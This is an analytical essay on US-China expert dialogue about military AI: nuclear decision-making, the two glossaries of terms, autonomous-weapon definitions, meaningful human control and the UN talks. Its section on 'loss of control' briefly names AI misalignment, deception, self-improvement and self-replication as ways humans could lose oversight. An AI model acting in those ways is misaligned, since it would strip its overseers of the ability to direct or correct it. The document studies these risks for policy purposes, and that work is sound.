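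The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves governments free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and communications, which all shape what the person deciding believes. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. A human in Petrov's place today might have the same authority but see only an AI system's confident summary. The Brookings article allows that a good AI system might sometimes show more restraint than people. It also argues for extending the rule to conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons, such as the one most of Kennedy's advisers recommended during the Cuban missile crisis.

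In the 2026 report, Sun called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and thought AI might bring some benefits there. Sun suggested examining these systems step by step to find the risks, and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the leaders' principle. Qi warned that if AI helps one country find another's hidden nuclear forces, the weaker side may fear losing them and be tempted to fire first, even with humans in full control of the decision. To reduce this danger, Qi proposed that countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

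### The official talks of 2026

The official talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 began that September, and the two governments then announced them under different names. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but many researchers reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, so the American name could mislead people about what the talks cover.

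Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not published an agenda, which left Washington to shape much of the discussion. That November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

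Qi had already suggested how such a channel might work. During an incident, the two governments would use it to establish whether an anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame. Each side would quickly share the time, the sector affected, how confident it was about the cause, any signs of deception, and what it had done to contain the problem. The proposal is modest enough to be practical, though each government would still have to believe what its rival told it.

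Weapons fit awkwardly into these talks because the first session was part of trade consultations. Even so, Bessent reported a principle from the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI. This principle is much broader than the Lima statement but also vaguer, because "involved" could describe an officer who approves every strike or one who approved the software a year earlier. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two countries remained at odds over AI chips and export controls despite the summit.

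### Military thinking inside China

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, offers some evidence on whether the army's thinking at home differs from what Chinese experts tell Americans about human control. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper for keywords and nearby phrases. The number of articles stating that a human commander has the last word when the army uses AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI increased more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for war, which is close to Fu's reason.

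The army's public message at home broadly matches what the Chinese experts told the Americans. But the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, and Lim notes that its articles show what the institution has authorised rather than what officers privately believe. Lim also doubts that the promise will hold. By January 2026, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. Lim reads the purges as a sign that Xi distrusts his commanders, and the army's turn to AI as partly an attempt to make up for them.

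Within China, "human control" may also serve to keep the Communist Party in command of the army. For *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) studied official, military and academic sources and found that Chinese debates put Party control first. An American may take the phrase as a safeguard for civilians, while a Chinese officer may also take it as a rule about who commands the army. Both aims rule out a machine deciding alone, but they could lead to different weapons. A system that obeys every order from the top satisfies the Party's concern even if the orders are reckless. The study also found that China is deliberately ambiguous, to balance international cooperation against national security.

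The experts speak only for themselves, which is a fair answer to the charge that they say one thing abroad while the army does another. Allen wrote in 2020 that the shared understandings were the experts' own and not necessarily their governments'. At the webinar, Schneider said that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military, and Lu stressed that his doubts about AGI were personal. A gap between their views and the army's would not make them insincere, but it would make their statements poor evidence of how the PLA will use AI, even though a few members of the Chinese team worked at PLA universities.

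## The two glossaries of military AI terms

The two teams agreed early on that humans should control AI-enabled weapons, but the extent of their agreement depended on what each meant by "control". From 2023 they spent much of the dialogue defining such terms. Brookings and CISS published the first definitions in August 2024 as two separate glossaries, and have added to them twice since.

### Why there are two

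Colin Kahl told the Brookings webinar that the lack of shared definitions had kept the teams from understanding each other precisely. Xiao Qian, who took the nuclear powers' joint glossary as a precedent, seems to have hoped for a single agreed text. The teams instead agreed on a common set of headings, and each wrote its own definitions under them. Andrew Forrest's phrase "common glossary" is therefore misleading, as is "shared glossary", which Xu (2025) used in the China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*.

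Separate glossaries let readers see where the two teams disagree. The teams would have had to negotiate each entry of a shared glossary, and the easiest way to finish would have been to choose wording vague enough for both. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in September 2023, said that when they discussed meaningful human control, they also tried to learn how each country's technology and security culture shaped its view. Xu quotes Dong as saying that the work is "about understanding why we define things differently". The drawback is that neither team has accepted any of the other's definitions.

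The entries for "decision point" show why comparing definitions was worthwhile. The Americans define it as a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts found no exact equivalent and instead described the process of decision-making, in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, assesses the situation and decides what the troops will do. An American who asks a Chinese counterpart for the decision points in a plan could easily get an account of how commanders make decisions instead of a list of moments.

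### What the teams published

According to CISS, the experts at the Milan round in September 2023 agreed that the joint terminology group would keep consulting regularly. A working group of 14, which did not include Yao, wrote the first Chinese glossary. It has 26 numbered entries under five headings: weapons, platforms, technologies, action and control, and the relationship between humans and machines. The American glossary began with the same five headings.

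| Date | American experts | Chinese experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | First glossary | *Interim Findings*, 26 entries |
| March 2025 | Nine more terms | Part I on AI risks, nine terms |
| January 2026 | One more term | Part II on AI risks, on "loss of control" |

The work slowed as the teams moved from terms about weapons to terms about risks. CISS reported that the two sides proposed 20 terms and defined nine at the twelfth round in February 2025. They then spent almost another year on "loss of control". This was probably partly because the teams could copy many of the early definitions from existing documents, while the newer terms had no settled meaning.

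Neither glossary is official. Brookings (2024) warns that none of the American definitions is authoritative and that government policy will supersede them. On autonomous weapons, though, both teams relied on official documents, so their disagreement about this term is also a disagreement between their governments. The Americans quoted a Pentagon directive of January 2023, and the Chinese drew on the *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which Beijing had submitted to the United Nations.

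### Two ways to define an autonomous weapon

The American glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if an operator can override it. The definition depends only on what the weapon can do and implies nothing about whether using it is lawful or wise.

The Chinese entry is closer to a policy. The CISS working group explained what autonomy is for, argued against general bans, and proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five traits:

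- **Lethality**: it carries enough of a payload to kill.
- **Full autonomy**: no human intervenes or has control at any time during the mission.
- **Irreversibility**: there is no means of terminating it after activation.
- **Indiscriminate killing**: it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution**: it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people predicted.

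An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. Its users must also follow the laws of war.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One might search for radar signals that match a stored list and dive onto the source without needing its operator's approval, though the operator could call off the attack by radio. Under the American definition, this munition is clearly an autonomous weapon. It remains one if the enemy jams the radio link, because it can still choose and attack a radar.

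The Chinese traits give a less simple result:

| Trait | Radio link working | Radio link jammed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | Yes, it can kill the radar's crew | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No, the operator can step in | Arguable, since the operator had control earlier in the flight |
| Irreversibility | No, the operator can call it off | Arguable, since the operator cannot stop it but a timer might |
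| Indiscriminate killing | No, it attacks only matching radars | No |
| Evolution | No, its software is fixed | No |

When the link works, the munition has one of the five traits and people can intervene at any time, so it is acceptable if its users obey the law. When the link is jammed, the munition still lacks at least two of the traits, so it isn't unacceptable, but it isn't acceptable either because nobody can intervene.

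The timer matters because the Chinese experts define "task termination" broadly. A task can end because the system has achieved its aim, run short of resources or met an obstacle it cannot overcome. A munition that crashes when its fuel runs out might therefore count as having a means of termination, even though no person can trigger it.

The gap covers more than this one case. Five yes-or-no traits allow 32 combinations, and only the one with all five is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon has to permit intervention and respect the laws of war. This rules out full autonomy, irreversibility and indiscriminate killing, so at most four combinations are acceptable and at least 27 are neither. Some of those 27 make no sense as weapons, but the jammed munition belongs among the 27 if it is judged by its condition after the jamming starts. If it is judged by its design, it stays acceptable, and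 the promise that people can intervene "at any time" is much weaker.

On a more generous reading of the Chinese text, "acceptable" is a standard that every weapon outside the ban must meet, so a munition that keeps searching for targets after losing contact would breach it. This reading would make the Chinese rules stricter than the American definition, which sets no such standard. The working group did not say which reading it intended.

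### Does the five-trait test prohibit anything?

Critics of the test object that hardly any weapon would meet it. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, called the test "remarkably narrow" because a weapon must have all five traits at once. Many systems with less than full autonomy, including some that China is developing, would escape the ban. Mako argued that these systems could still fail to tell civilians from combatants, and that it would be harder to hold a commander responsible for what the systems did.

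A machine that kills everyone in a district, accepts no orders after launch and cannot be stopped would not be unacceptable under this test if it never learned, because it would lack one of the five traits, evolution. Existing law already forbids such an attack because it is indiscriminate. It is also hard to think of an army that would want a weapon with all five traits, since a machine that kills regardless of target and changes unpredictably would endanger its owner too.

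The Chinese experts gave three reasons for avoiding a broader ban. Autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if it plays no part in killing. Even within what they call the killing chain (observation, orientation, decision and action), automating some links need not make a weapon indiscriminate. General prohibitions could also weaken countries' legitimate defences or restrict peaceful uses of the same technology.

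These are reasonable objections to banning autonomy as such, but not to banning weapons with two or three of the worst traits. A rule against lethal weapons that nobody can stop, for example, would not apply to reconnaissance drones.

*China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes a study in which Chinese delegates to the UN talks told interviewers that they did not consider the definition narrow. They thought weapons without any human oversight might soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If such weapons did appear, the ban would have something to prohibit, but it would not address the many weapons that people supervise badly. The value of the Chinese approach therefore depends mostly on how strictly states would regulate the "acceptable" weapons.

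### Meaningful human control

The American team took its definition of meaningful human control from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It has three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

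The Chinese working group noted that this is a scholarly concept, not an official military term. The group understood it to mean that people confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when verifying a target and before a strike, and never rely only on the sensors or the machine's own prediction.

Suppose a commander sends the radar-hunting munition over an area with three enemy air-defence radars and no civilian ones. The commander knows how long it can fly, tests have shown that it rarely confuses signals, and the crew is well trained. All three American conditions can be met at launch, and they can still hold after the jamming begins if the commander allowed for it. If the commander doesn't know about a nearby airport radar with a similar signal, the second condition fails even with a perfect radio link.

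The Chinese experts do not consider the ability to call off the munition enough for meaningful human control, because an operator who stays silent has not confirmed anything. This creates a tension in their glossary, where the munition can be an acceptable weapon because people can intervene at any time, yet still not be under meaningful human control.

| How the munition works | Autonomous weapon (US) | Meaningful human control (US) | Meaningful human control (Chinese) |
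| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator must approve the target and the strike | No | Only if the operator is well informed | Yes |
| The operator can call off the strike | Yes | Yes, if the commander knew enough at launch | No |
| Jamming has cut the link | Yes | Yes, if the commander allowed for jamming | No |

Each definition is stricter than the other in some cases. An operator who approves forty targets an hour without studying them provides the confirmations that the Chinese experts want, but not the informed decisions that the American definition requires. A commander can meet all the conditions of the American definition hours before a strike, while the Chinese definition requires a person to be available when it happens.

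Elsewhere in the Chinese glossary, machines have a larger role. In the entry for "chain of decision", the AI system identifies the target and then verifies it, which includes checking whether the laws of war allow an attack. This is consistent with meaningful human control only if a person then checks the system's conclusion. The American entries on the same subject come from general targeting doctrine and hardly mention AI, so they don't settle how much of this work software may do.

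### Loss of control and the other risk terms

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. They list possible causes including misalignment, in which the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and abilities such as deception, self-improvement and self-replication. Li Qiang, a military lawyer in the Chinese working group, wrote the Chinese definition in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). CISS published the glossary on 20 January 2026, the day Brookings added its last term. Li considers an AI system out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

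The "or" makes Li's definition much broader than the American one. If the munition heads for an airport radar by mistake while its operator can still call it off, control is lost in Li's sense but not in the American one. If jamming cuts the link and the munition then hits the intended radar, control is lost under both definitions, at least if read literally. The American examples suggest that the definition was meant for far more capable systems, but its wording doesn't exclude a simple weapon with a broken radio.

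Li also counted as loss of control some cases that American experts would more often call misuse. Drawing on a Chinese framework for AI safety, Li listed a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in which terrorists use a model to learn how to make them. The model may be doing exactly what its user asks. Two sides discussing "loss of control" could therefore have different problems in mind, with one worried about a model that resists people and the other about people using a model to do harm. These problems need different remedies, since better oversight of a model's goals would not stop a terrorist who had stolen a copy of it.

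Li suggested judging control of an AI system by two tests from international law that help decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. It has "effective control" over particular acts if it gave direct orders for them. An army that built the munition and planned its flight would have overall control, but perhaps not effective control over the choice of one radar among three.

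The comparison helps separate control of a mission from control of a single strike, but it is risky as a test of responsibility. Unlike a munition, the members of an armed group make their own choices and can stand trial. An army that launches a weapon should not be able to escape blame by showing that it never ordered that particular strike.

Two of the American terms of March 2025 have numerical thresholds. A risk is catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's people, or would immediately put at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use, even temporarily. The definition of existential risk uses the same percentages, applied to the whole world. The American team cited a book on Pentagon planning in the 1960s, when officials used similar figures to decide how much damage the United States must be able to inflict to deter a Soviet attack.

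Percentages make the terms less vague but have odd results. The population threshold is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. An event that permanently harmed 100 million people would therefore meet the threshold in the United States, but not in China unless it also ruined half the country's infrastructure. A one-day blackout that disabled half of either country's infrastructure would also qualify. Many researchers use "existential" for human extinction or a collapse without recovery, whereas an event that harmed a fifth of humanity could leave most people unhurt.

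The American definitions of escalation are closer to the crises the teams had been simulating. Escalation means crossing a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. It is unintentional if the state that crossed the threshold did not mean to or did not foresee that it would. If the munition drifts over a border and destroys a radar that the neighbour uses to watch for nuclear missiles, the neighbour may think a much larger attack is starting, even if the owner sees only a stray weapon.

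### The same dispute at the United Nations

Governments have been arguing about similar definitions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported.

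The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon will decide which weapons any rules cover. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the draft's description of these weapons the foundation for all the later provisions and warns against narrowing it (ICRC, 2026). In the 2025 version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text*, a lethal autonomous weapon can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters in advance.

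The radar-hunting munition would therefore be covered, although a person chose radars as the kind of target. A United Nations transcript from 2026 records the same interpretation, that a system that picks objects from within a class of targets is not excluded. This approach is much closer to the American glossary than to the five traits, since it does not require a weapon to be unstoppable or able to learn. Washington evidently opposes binding rules for reasons other than the basic definition.

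Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted that the chair of the talks had removed "identify" and then put it back. The word matters because a weapon must perform all three tasks to count, so adding a task can narrow the definition. A government could argue that its officers had already identified the enemy's radars and that the munition only selected and attacked one. This is why the sentence about parameters is needed.

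The draft, as quoted by ThePrint, also calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the Pentagon's preferred word, with "control", which Chinese delegates emphasise. Both countries could accept it and still disagree about the munition, because one might be satisfied by a well-informed decision at launch while the other expected a person to confirm the strike. Negotiators who had read the two glossaries would know to ask which of these the phrase requires.

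The definition matters even more because China supports a binding agreement only "when conditions are ripe", which, as Mako explains in the Lieber Institute article, means after countries agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging progress towards binding rules. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can delay the rules for as long as it objects to the definition.
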